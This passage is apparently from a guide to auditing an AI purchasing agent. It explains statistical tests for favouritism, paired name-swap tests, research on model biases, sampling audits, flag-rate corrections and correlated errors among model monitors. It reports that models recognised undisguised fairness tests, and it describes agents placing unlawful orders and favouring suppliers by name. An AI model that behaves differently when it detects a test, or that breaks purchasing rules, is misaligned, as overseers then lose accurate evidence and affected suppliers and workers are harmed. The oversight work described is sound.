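The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the pairs the company flags. The company sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It finds the largest p-value within its limit, then flags that pair and every pair before it. If only A and B had a p-value of 0.016 (1.6%) and the rest were above their limits, the company would flag nothing. If seven pairs had that p-value, it would flag all seven, because the limit for the seventh is 1.75%.

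The company does not need to correct for the other 19 pairs if B complained before anyone had looked at the figures and the company tested only that complaint. Otherwise, it can treat the 224 orders as a lead and test A and B again on next year's ties. It should also count repeated checks of the same pair as additional tests, because testing an unbiased agent every month on new data at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

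### How many ties a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a preference that really exists, so it corresponds to a detection rate. Testers often aim for 80%. At the 5% level, the number of ties needed is roughly (1.4 ÷ d)², where d is the distance between the agent's true preference and 50%. (The 1.4 is half of 1.96 + 0.84, the standard deviations required for the 5% level and for 80% power.)

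| Share of ties that go to A | Ties needed to test one pair | Time needed at 400 ties a year | Ties needed per pair when testing 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 6 months | about 370 |
| 56% | 544 | 16 months | about 1,040 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 12 years | about 9,300 |

(The last column uses the simple correction, with a limit of 0.25%.)

Detecting a preference half as large takes four times as many ties. Even with the 400 ties in the example, the test would detect a true preference of 56% only about two-thirds of the time. "No significant preference" therefore means little unless the company also reports how large a preference the test could have detected.

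Twelve years is too long to wait to detect a 52% preference, especially since the company may replace the model several times before then. The company can get more data by pooling pairs that share a feature, for example all ties between a well-known supplier and a little-known one. But pooling only helps if the agent's preference follows that feature.

### Other explanations for an uneven split

An uneven split doesn't show that the agent cares who the supplier is. Suppose the quotes arrive in alphabetical order more often than not, so A comes first in 280 of the 400 ties, and suppose the agent tends to choose whichever quote is first:

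| | Ties | Agent chose A | Agent chose B | Agent chose the first quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 280 | 182 | 98 | 65% |
| B listed first | 120 | 42 | 78 | 65% |
| Total | 400 | 224 | 176 | 65% |

The agent treats A and B identically here. The whole difference comes from the order of the quotes, so the company can remove it by shuffling them. Real models can behave this way. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested seven models choosing between software tools with the same function, and found that they either fixated on one provider or favoured tools listed earlier.

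Price, quality and region can mislead in the same way. If the company counts offers within $5 of each other as equal, A might still always be cheaper. A might also have fewer late deliveries, or a warehouse closer to the offices that order the most paper. The company should write down what makes two offers equal before it counts anything. It should then compare choices only where these factors match, which it can do only for factors it has recorded.

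Matching on the wrong factor can also hide favouritism. For example, if the agent itself rates the suppliers' quality and overrates supplier A, comparing only suppliers with equal ratings would make its choices look fair.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, show how much work a fair comparison takes. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers, and recorded which search results each model selected. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers compared results from different websites only if they met the same requirements. They also presented every list in all its rotations, so that each result appeared once in each position. Some websites face stronger competition than others, so the researchers then rated each website on its wins and losses,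 adjusting for the strength of its opponents as chess ratings do.

All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others. They all favoured Walmart, for instance, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Among the four most common websites in each of the three domains, a typical favoured website's selection rate was 15 percentage points above average, and a typical disfavoured website's was 18 points below.

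These preferences could outweigh the user's request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which only one result met an extra requirement and the model selected just one of the two. When the result that failed the requirement came from a favoured website and the other came from a disfavoured one, the models typically chose the failing result 68% of the time. When the websites were reversed, they chose it 2% of the time.

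Two results that meet the same listed requirements can still differ in other ways, so matching alone doesn't prove that a website's name influences the choice. The researchers changed the name to test whether it does.

### Changing one feature at a time

Song and colleagues swapped only the website labels on results, keeping the titles and descriptions the same. In every domain, every model selected the same content more often under a favoured label. Because nothing else changes in a paired test like this one, price, quality and region can't explain a difference in the choices.

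The purchasing company could run each of 500 test cases twice, once with A's name on a particular quote and once with B's. Suppose the quote has the same result under both names in 440 cases. In the other 60, it wins only under A's name 42 times and only under B's name 18 times. An agent may change its choice between runs for no reason, so the 60 changes alone are not evidence of favouritism. But random changes should go each way about equally often, and a split as uneven as 42 to 18 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

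The company can run the test before the agent places any real orders, without waiting for ties to occur. It can also rerun the same cases whenever someone updates the model.

However, a supplier's name can carry information. If a model has read about A's product recalls, it may choose B for a reason the company would accept. A paired test also covers only the features the testers thought of changing, and its test cases may differ from real orders.

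### Two audits that changed the applicant's name

Most of the careful work on paired tests concerns discrimination against people. Researchers send out applications that are identical except for a name that suggests a particular race or gender. Studies of language models have found bias in different directions, possibly because the result depends on how the question is asked. On a benchmark about charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side.

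Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field, they paired each of 12 invented applications with 40 names. Five models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four, with ties allowed. Including follow-up tests, the models answered 40,726 requests.

Before collecting the data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts in each of three fields and three question formats. None was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. An application's position in the list mattered about as much as any demographic feature. Being listed first raised an application by 0.094 standard deviations in the rankings, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, and the difference could be due to chance.

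To find out what their test could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The test measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the charitable-aid study for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

The models also recognised obvious tests. When they ranked four applications that were identical except for the names, they gave all four the same rank every time. When the researchers asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of these groups as tests of fairness or bias. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal ranks are no evidence of how they treat race. The researchers therefore relied on disguised groups that mixed stronger and weaker applications,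 with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models described only 2% of those groups as tests.

A purchasing company could disguise its test in the same way, by placing the renamed quote among ordinary quotes with different prices. It would also have to shuffle the list, because a purchasing agent has to choose one supplier and may take the first of two identical quotes.

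Even an experienced tester can get the pairing wrong. In one follow-up, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. Vohra and Ravikiran then found that their schedule had put the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared scores on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure discrimination by agents that act instead of answering questions. They used the same three fields and six groups of names, which combined three racial groups with two genders. The models made each decision under several sets of instructions, including one to decide directly, one to reason step by step, and one to imagine a debate between two reviewers. Another set allowed the model to ask for more information, but it never received any. Every decision was a single reply, and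 no software carried out an action, so the results may not apply to an agent that works through many steps.

Four models made 7,909 decisions. To test each combination of model, field and instructions, the researchers shuffled the group labels among the six versions of each application 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled averages differed as much as the real ones. This method requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. After correction, 4 of 34 combinations showed a difference between groups, all of them in hiring. The gaps between the highest and lowest groups were between 1.4 and 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, much smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same application. White male names had the lowest average in all four, but the test can show only that the groups differ, not which group the model disfavours.

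When a company compares several suppliers at once, the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of suppliers, even if the suppliers don't differ. The researchers overlooked this in an earlier draft of this study. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two repeated runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and read it as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random scores is normally about 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from the number of groups.

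### Comparing selection rates

If an agent screens job applicants, the company also needs to compare how often the agent selects people from each group, because of disparate-impact law. The US employment regulator's four-fifths rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. One of Morla and colleagues' 34 combinations fell below 0.8, with a ratio of 0.77. In that combination, the model advanced 50% of applications with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names.

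The ratio doesn't account for sample size, so a company should also test whether the difference in selection rates is statistically significant. An agent can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose it selects 30% of 200 applicants from one group and 22.5% of 200 from another. The ratio is 0.75, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. With 2,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 90% and 85%, the ratio is higher, at 0.94, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

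### Leanings in commercial choices

Agents can also be systematically biased about prices and products. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain in 9,840 simulated negotiations. In each one, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. When the same model played both sides, the buyer got on average 40% of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

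The results also depended on which models faced each other. Against models from other companies, the strongest Qwen model kept 27% of the profit as a seller, while Google's kept 48%. A purchasing agent could therefore pay different prices to suppliers with identical costs because the suppliers' agents use different models. Each contract might look reasonable on its own, so finding the difference would require comparing many of them.

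The prompt told each agent how much a delay would cost each side, and these settings affected the division of profit more than the choice of provider did. They accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. A manager could therefore change who benefits by editing a number in the instructions. The simulation left out the approval steps and cost databases that companies normally use, so real differences may be smaller.

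Marketing claims can also change an agent's choice. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on choosing between products, where one product met every requirement and each of the others missed one. When the researchers added a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" to a worse product, every model's accuracy in picking the best product fell by at least 18 percentage points. GPT-4o's fell from 86% to 66.5%. Flash-sale messages lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points but barely affected the other three.

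The developers have since replaced all four models. The test also deliberately used products of similar quality. In a separate hiring test, such cues had almost no effect on GPT-4o when the best candidate was ahead by two criteria instead of one. An agent's biases therefore matter most when the options are nearly equal, which is also when its choice is hardest to criticise.

Instructions can reduce these effects but may not remove them. GPT-4o lost 19.5 points to sales claims without a warning about misleading cues, and 8.5 points with one. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how a smaller model, GPT-4.1-Nano, chose between sellers on Amazon. When told to prioritise price, the model chose the cheapest seller in 70% of cases, up from 48.4%.

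Evidence about what models choose is more useful here than evidence about what they write. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* that models gave systematically different answers to questionnaires about ethics and green supply chains, and that describing a company's culture changed the answers. They didn't test whether a model that rates sustainability highly buys from greener suppliers.

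### When a leaning breaks a rule

Whether an agent's preference breaks a rule depends on what the rule requires and what causes the preference. A company may want its agent to stay with suppliers it knows, and an agent that bargains hard for the buyer is doing its job. The equal-treatment rule allows an agent to choose supplier A because its deliveries arrive on time, but not because of its name when the offers are equal.

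Some statistically significant preferences are too small to be worth acting on. If the agent chose A in 51% of 100,000 ties, that would be overwhelming evidence of a preference, but B would have lost only 1,000 of the 50,000 orders it could expect. The company should decide in advance how large a difference it will tolerate, and have its lawyers confirm that the law allows any tolerance at all, since it may not for a preference based on the race of a supplier's owner.

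When quotes are truly tied, the company can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary software choose a supplier at random. It could also hide suppliers' names while the agent compares quotes. When Song and colleagues hid the names and addresses of websites, the models' preferences weakened. However, other details in a quote may still reveal the supplier.

### What statistics revealed about stock options

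The best-known example of a population test exposing hidden misconduct involves executive stock options. Companies often pay executives in these options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the award. The lower the price that day, the more valuable the option. An award on a day when the price was low could be good luck, and the record of that award alone would not show otherwise.

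Lie (2005), in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards*, looked at 5,977 awards to chief executives between 1992 and 2002 together. Relative to what market movements would predict, share prices fell by about 3% in the 30 trading days before the 1,668 awards that he could identify as unscheduled, then rose by about 2% in the 10 days after. The pattern was weaker for awards that came on roughly the same date every year, where executives had less freedom to choose the day.

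Executives might have achieved this by using inside knowledge of their own companies. To test that explanation, Lie examined the part of the returns that market-wide movements predicted. That part was also unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterwards. To choose such dates in advance, executives would have needed an extraordinary ability to forecast the whole market over a few days, so Lie concluded that companies had probably chosen at least some of the dates in hindsight.

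He cautioned that the analysis could find backdating in the aggregate but might be useless for identifying the companies responsible, and that it wasn't clear that backdating violated the option plans. US regulators later carried out many investigations, which had to establish what individual companies had done. Backdating could be legal if the board approved it and the company reported it properly, and share prices alone could not show whether they had.

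A company that finds an uneven split between suppliers is in a similar position. It can use the result to decide where to investigate, and then look for evidence in the agent's instructions and stated reasons, and in a paired test.

### What population tests miss

Population tests miss rare violations, such as a few purchases that break sanctions law. Checking each purchase could catch them, and random audits can help estimate how many violations those checks miss.

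Opposite biases can also cancel out. Suppose the agent gives A 120 of 200 ties in the north and 80 of 200 in the south. The total is 200 out of 400, so a test of the total would find no bias. Yet a split as uneven as the one in each region would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time. Something similar may have happened in Morla and colleagues' study, where one model gave Black male names the lowest average score under one set of instructions and white male names the lowest under another, though neither result was quite significant. Splitting the data by region or instruction can reveal such patterns, but every split adds tests and leaves fewer choices in each.

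If B asks which orders it lost to favouritism, the company can say only that an even split would have given B 24 more, and that the number lost to a real preference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 43. To estimate the probability that a particular order would have gone to B, the company would have to rerun that order many times with the names swapped, using the same model and instructions.

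## Auditing outcomes and random samples

A statistical test can miss a few unlawful purchases among thousands, and companies often hope that an audit will find them. People use "audit" for two activities. An outcome audit examines the results of the agent's decisions. A random-sample audit picks some decisions at random and examines each in depth, including the quotes, the messages and the supplier's certificate.

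An outcome audit would find no problem with the toner order, because good cartridges arrived in two days at the lowest price on offer, but a sample audit that happened to include the order would find that the supplier had no certificate.

### When good results reward a violation

Suppose a manager scores the agent each month on cost, quality and delivery time. The unlawful toner order would score well, because it cost $2,400 less than the cheapest lawful offer, which was $5,200.

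The score does the most harm when the company acts on it. If the company uses it to choose between two models, it will tend to choose the one that ignores certificates more often. An employee who edits the agent's instructions to raise its score may unintentionally steer it towards uncertified suppliers.

Adding compliance to the score as one more item helps only partly, since a big enough saving can outweigh a violation. The company could instead exclude unlawful orders from the savings and compare each price only with offers the agent could lawfully have accepted. The $5,200 order would then count as the best available.

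### When results are the only evidence

The company has to look at outcomes to check compliance with the forced-labour rule. For example, US law bars cotton from Xinjiang, a region of China, because of concerns over forced labour. If the agent buys cotton uniforms, the documents on file may not show that the cotton came from there.

US customs officials have tested clothes for banned cotton from Xinjiang. Isotopic testing measures stable forms of elements such as carbon and hydrogen in the cotton, which vary with where the plant grew. Reuters' *US Customs finds garments made with banned Chinese cotton* (2023) reports that about 27% of tests on shoes and garments collected in May 2023 showed links to Xinjiang, and Just Style's *Isotopic testing shows ten of 37 garments contain Xinjiang cotton* gives the count as 10 of 37. Officials may have picked goods they already suspected, so 27% is not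 an estimate for all imported clothing. The Business of Fashion describes a later study in which researchers, some from testing companies, found traces of the banned cotton in 19% of a sample from US and global retailers. Testing companies have an interest in such findings, and they declined to name the retailers.

*Shein Cotton Clothes Tied To Xinjiang a Region Accused of Forced Labor* (Bloomberg, 2022) reports that a laboratory testing for Bloomberg twice found Xinjiang cotton in clothes Shein had shipped to the United States, while Shein's website said the company carried out regular audits aimed at ensuring zero tolerance of forced labour. Shein didn't dispute the results. The results show where the cotton grew, but not how the workers who picked it were treated.

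Inspections of working conditions, known as social audits, often do not go far enough up the supply chain to find such cotton. Many take place once a year and cover only direct suppliers, according to ISEAL, a sustainability standards organisation. A uniform factory can therefore pass while the mill that spins its yarn buys banned cotton. Nova (2024), a labour-rights advocate, blamed cost in testimony to a congressional commission. He argued that companies can afford thousands of inspections a year only with methods that cover dozens or hundreds of labour standards at once.

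At the same hearing, a senior US labour official went further, telling the commission that social audits in China "should not be seen as an authoritative source" on human rights conditions, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Uyghur compliance audits fig leaf*. If workers can't speak freely, an inspection report with no findings is weak evidence that conditions are good.

The problem also affects carmakers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senate report highlights forced labor concerns in auto sector* describes a Senate committee's investigation, which found that cars or components two companies had shipped to the United States contained parts from a banned Chinese supplier. A carmaker that screens only its direct suppliers can miss such a part if it arrives inside another company's component.

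A purchasing company can test goods where a suitable test exists, trace materials back to their source, and follow reports from workers and outside investigators, but all of these are difficult. An isotopic test, for example, cannot show whether the person who assembled a toner cartridge was free to leave. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some observers blame import fraud and limited access to tracing technology for the difficulty of enforcing the US ban on goods made with forced labour.

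### How many decisions to sample

If 1% of the agent's decisions are violations, a decision picked at random has a 99% chance of being compliant. The chance that n randomly picked decisions are all compliant is 0.99ⁿ. More generally, if p is the share of decisions that are violations, the chance of finding at least one violation in a random sample of n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of decisions that are violations | Chance that 100 reviews include a violation | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
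|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

Reviewing 299 decisions would take about 150 hours at half an hour each. Reviewing 2,995 would take about 1,500 hours, a month's work for nine people. The formula assumes that the company makes far more decisions than it samples. If exactly 10 of the month's 10,000 purchases were violations, about 2,600 reviews would be enough.

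A company that reviews 299 random decisions and finds no violations can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is at most about 1%. If its agents make 10,000 decisions a month, that still allows for around 100 violations a month.

The table's figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every violation they see. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read 80 conversations with the food-ordering agent, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one had caught a real defect that the other had missed. At a violation rate of 1%, a reviewer who recognises only 80% of violations needs 373 reviews instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

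Financial auditors also work from samples. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, defines audit sampling as testing fewer than all of the items in a group to evaluate some characteristic of the group. When auditors test whether a company follows its own controls, the sample size depends partly on the failure rate they can tolerate, the rate they expect, and the risk they accept of relying too much on the controls, according to an earlier wording of the standard. If the company tolerates no violations, as it may with sanctions, a sample cannot confirm compliance.

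### Random or risk-based selection

Reviewers can find more violations by choosing purchases that look suspicious. Suppose 500 of the agent's 10,000 monthly purchases have a warning sign, such as a new supplier or a price just under $1,000, and 50 of those 500 are violations. The other 9,500 purchases contain another 50. On average, reviewers would find 30 violations if they checked 300 of the suspicious purchases, but only three if they checked 300 chosen at random from all 10,000.

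However, the suspicious group's violation rate is 10%, ten times the overall rate, so it would greatly overstate how often the agent commits violations. Reviewing only those purchases would also miss the other 50 violations. To estimate the overall rate, the company can sample both groups at random and weight each group's violation rate by the group's size.

Auditors have used both approaches on the payment cards that US federal employees use for small purchases. For GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), auditors drew a random sample of 300 from more than 17 million purchases. They took 100 from the Defense Department, 100 from the Department of Veterans Affairs and 100 from the other covered agencies combined, then weighted the results. They estimated that 22% of purchases lacked complete approval documents, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and that about 2% were improper.

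The sample contained only five improper purchases. One was a $2 purchase that somebody had approved by mistake, another was part of a split purchase, and two had no documents. Ignoring the weighting, five in 300 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 3.8%. That range would be nearly the same if the government had made 17,000 purchases instead of 17 million, because precision depends mainly on sample size.

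GAO also picked 20 purchases that looked suspicious, and none turned out to be improper. A purchase from a doughnut shop was food for a Coast Guard vessel. In another case, the cardholder and the merchant had the same name because the housing department pays its inspectors that way. Reviewers needed the supporting documents, and sometimes an interview, to clear these purchases. GAO cautioned that its targeted search was not designed to estimate how common improper purchases were.

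Targeting worked better at the US National Archives (NARA). In the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), outside auditors selected 49 high-risk transactions from 11,153. They looked for warning signs such as apparent split purchases, purchases on weekends or holidays, and payments from closed accounts. Among other problems, they found 11 cases without enough evidence that the goods had arrived. They also found that one employee had paid the same merchant $3,209.77 and $2,584.94 one minute apart for a single truck shipment. Together the payments exceeded the employee's $5,000 limit.

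A random sample of single payments would probably have missed that pair, and a reviewer who saw only one of the two payments might have passed it. To check the certification rule, reviewers should therefore look up related orders whenever they examine an order. To check the daily cap, they should sample days instead of purchases, or check all 30 days.

Auditors can also sample at random within a high-risk group. For CIGIE's *Purchase Card Initiative Report* (2018), federal inspectors general tested a random sample of 1,255 high-risk transactions from a total of 1.8 million. According to FEDweek's *IG council calls for tighter controls over purchase cards*, 501 of them (40%) broke a requirement, though the inspectors found no evidence of fraud. The 40% rate applies only to the high-risk group, so it can't be used to estimate violations across all 1.8 million transactions.

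Government auditors have for years separated measuring how widespread control weaknesses are from finding examples of abuse. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) used statistical samples to test controls and searched the data separately for examples of abuse. GAO estimated from the samples that nearly 41% of transactions lacked proper authorisation, independent confirmation of delivery, or both.

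### Checking what the monitor passed

A monitor's flags are a risk-based selection, so reviewing them can't reveal the violations the monitor missed. In the earlier example, the per-decision check missed 10 of the 100 violations, which remained among 9,712 unflagged purchases. A random sample of 300 unflagged purchases would have a 27% chance of including at least one of those 10.

If the reviewers find nothing in those 300, the monitor may still have missed almost 100 violations, so its detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 100%. A clean sample of this size can rule out a very bad monitor, but it can't confirm a detection rate of 90%.

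The company can improve its chances by sampling only purchases that could have broken the rule. The certification rule applies only above $1,000. If all 10 missed violations were among 2,000 unflagged purchases above that amount, a sample of 300 from this group would have an 80% chance of including at least one. The company can also combine several months of samples, as long as nobody changed the agent or the monitor over those months.

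Random checks matter most when a monitor raises no flags. The food-ordering agent's gate raised none, and Zhang and colleagues only learned that it had let defects through when they had people read the conversations.

### Correcting the flag rate

The flag rate before review is a poor estimate of the violation rate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed violations. In the example, the check flagged 288 of 10,000 purchases (2.88%), although only 1% were violations.

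If v is the true share of violations, then:

flag rate = detection rate × v + false-alarm rate × (1 − v)

Solving for v gives:

v = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% flags 2.88% of cases, the estimated violation rate is (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 0.88 / 88, or 1%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that judge other models' work.

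The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. With the same 288 flags and a detection rate of 90%, the results for different false-alarm rates are:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated share of violations | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 211 |
| 1.5% | 1.6% | 156 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2.5% | 0.4% | 43 |
| 3% | −0.1% | Impossible |

An error of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate by more than half, because 99% of purchases are compliant and even a small change in that rate produces many flags. The detection rate matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 1% to 1.13%.

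As in the last row, the estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. It becomes unstable when the detection and false-alarm rates are close together, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If a monitor flags nothing, the formula never gives an estimate above zero, however many violations there are.

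Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes a lot of work. If the check flags 20 of 1,000 purchases that the company knows to be compliant, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.3% and 3.1%. The estimated number of violations could then be anything from zero to about 180.

The error rates may also differ between the test cases and the real ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers measured their model's error rates on 164 pairs of comments and included the uncertainty of those rates in their results. But the pairs all involved AI reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that the researchers assumed, without testing, that the rates also applied to pairs of human reviewers. A purchasing company would make a similar assumption if it measured its monitor's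 error rates on toner orders and applied them to software licences.

Once people have reviewed every flag, the number of violations can be estimated more simply, without the false-alarm rate, by dividing the number of confirmed flags by the detection rate. If reviewers correctly confirm 90 of the 288 flags and the detection rate is 90%, the estimate is 90 / 0.9 = 100 violations.

### Late findings and their causes

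An audit usually finds an unlawful purchase after the company has paid for it, so the company then has to try to recover the money. GAO calls this "pay-and-chase" when the purchase was fraudulent. If an audit finds forced labour, the company can stop buying from the supplier, but it can't undo what happened to the workers.

Findings also have no effect if nobody acts on them. NARA's inspector general recommended better controls against split purchases in 2019. NARA had still not put them in place in August 2025, and the new audit found the two payments made a minute apart.

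The evidence may disappear while the company waits. In GAO's 2017 review, two agencies at first couldn't show that managers had approved certain purchases. They had relied on a bank to keep the records for three years, but its online system kept approval histories for only two.

Tracing a bad result back to a decision can be harder still. If a laboratory finds banned cotton in one uniform, and the warehouse has mixed uniforms from three suppliers, nobody may be able to tell which order it came from. Recording a batch number for each delivery would help, but the problem may have begun before or after the order. An employee may have approved the supplier a year earlier without asking where its cotton came from, or the supplier may have switched to a different mill after the agent placed the order. In the second case, changing the agent's instructions wouldn't prevent a repeat. The company would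 need contracts that require suppliers to report such changes, and a way to test whether they do.

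## Combining the checks and testing whether they work

No single check covers all four of the purchasing agent's rules, so the company needs several of them, and each alert has to reach someone who can act on it. A workable plan could look like this:

| When | Check | Who receives the alert | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each order | Certificate lookup above $1,000; search of sanctions and forced-labour lists | Compliance officer | Software blocks clear violations and holds undecidable orders |
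| Before each order | Running total for the day; total of related orders over seven days | Budget holder; compliance officer for split orders | Software holds the order |
| Before orders that need interpretation | Second model compares the order with the rule | Trained reviewer | Reviewer releases or rejects it the same day |
| Every night | Comparison with bank and card records; repeat lookup on the day's orders | Finance team | Staff cancel it if the supplier hasn't shipped |
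| Every month | Random sample of unflagged orders; paired tests on supplier names | Internal audit | Staff correct individual violations |
| Every quarter | Population test for favouritism | Internal audit and head of purchasing | Past orders stand, but the company changes how the agent chooses |
| Every year, and after any credible report | Outcome audit of the riskiest suppliers | Legal team | Company stops new orders while it investigates |

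The person who receives an alert should not be the employee who asked for the goods, or a manager whose bonus depends on the agent's savings. Every alert also needs a deadline, and a substitute to handle it when that person is away. If nobody reads an overnight alert for a week, the supplier will probably have shipped the goods by then.

When a check finds a violation after delivery, the company's lawyers should decide whether to return the goods and whether to report the purchase. With a sanctioned supplier, even accepting a refund may need permission. Staff should also look for other orders that broke the rules for the same reason. If the company discovers on the 20th that a supplier lost its certificate on the 3rd, it has to review every order above $1,000 placed with that supplier since the 3rd.

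### What the checks still miss

Suppose that the agent would commit 100 countable violations a month if nothing stopped it, and that the checks perform as follows. (The figures in this example are invented.)

| Type of violation | Violations | Found | Detection rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup can decide it | 60 | 57 | 95% | 3 |
| It needs judgment | 30 | 21 | 70% | 9 |
| It spans several decisions | 10 | 8 | 80% | 2 |
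| Total | 100 | 86 | 86% | 14 |

The three missed lookups might come from an outdated register, the nine judgment cases from eco-labels that the model wrongly accepted as equivalent, and the last two from orders split across different supplier names.

The company could buy a live register that raises the first detection rate to 99%, a better judgment check that raises the second to 85%, or a better sequence check that raises the third to 95%. Which of these removes the most missed violations depends on what the agent tends to do wrong:

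| | 60 lookup, 30 judgment, 10 sequence | 85 lookup, 10 judgment, 5 sequence | 60 lookup, 10 judgment, 30 sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed before any upgrade | 14 | 8.25 | 12 |
| Reduction from a live register | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Reduction from a better judgment check | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reduction from a better sequence check | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 |

Price can change which improvement should come first. If the live register costs $1,000 a month and the better judgment check costs $6,000, then with the original mix the register costs about $420 for each extra violation found, and the judgment check about $1,330. The seriousness of the violations matters too. If the three missed lookups are sanctions violations and the nine judgment cases are borderline eco-labels, the company should fix the lookup first.

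Reviewers' mistakes would add to the 14 violations that get through. Software can block the 57 lookup violations by itself, but if reviewers uphold only 80% of the other 29 correct flags, about six more violations get through. That is more than any of the upgrades would remove from the original mix. Training reviewers better, or giving them fewer false alarms to read, might then be the best improvement.

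The count of 14 excludes favouritism, because when an agent gives supplier A 224 of 400 equal contests, nobody can say which of those orders was the violation. It will also leave out most goods made with forced labour, since the company can count only the cases it learns about. The board's report therefore needs separate lines for the number of violations found, the estimated number missed, the result of the favouritism test with the smallest preference it could have detected, and the suppliers that someone has inspected.

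### When two checks make the same mistakes

Adding a second model that also catches 70% of judgment cases would reduce the nine missed cases, but how much depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both models would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the 30 cases, or 2.7.

The multiplication is wrong if both models find the same cases hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the general formula. If each check misses a share p of violations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

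share that both miss = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

When ρ is 0, this is the simple product. When ρ is 1, the second check misses exactly what the first one missed. For values in between, *SynthAVE* (2026) offers a rough guide. It used 21 model-based judges to validate e-commerce data and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Applied to the purchasing agent's 30 judgment cases, those values give:

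| Second model | ρ | Violations that both models miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Different family | 0.34 | 4.8 |
| Same family | 0.53 | 6.0 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 9.0 |

So a second model still helps, but by much less than the multiplication suggests. It also adds false alarms of its own.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind. Two agents triaged 82,332 test cases, and each was wrong slightly less than 20% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The system's final answer was wrong in 17,000 cases, and the two agents agreed in 57% of these. If a company sent an order to a person only when two models disagreed, no person would review such cases.

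Failures can overlap even more when two agents run on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that one such agent failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. Both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. The link between failures persisted when the agents never saw each other's work, so it can't come only from one agent passing its errors to the other. Using models from different vendors weakened the link but didn't remove it.

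Adding more models brings little benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed on the main dataset, they were still wrong 9% of the time. A vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

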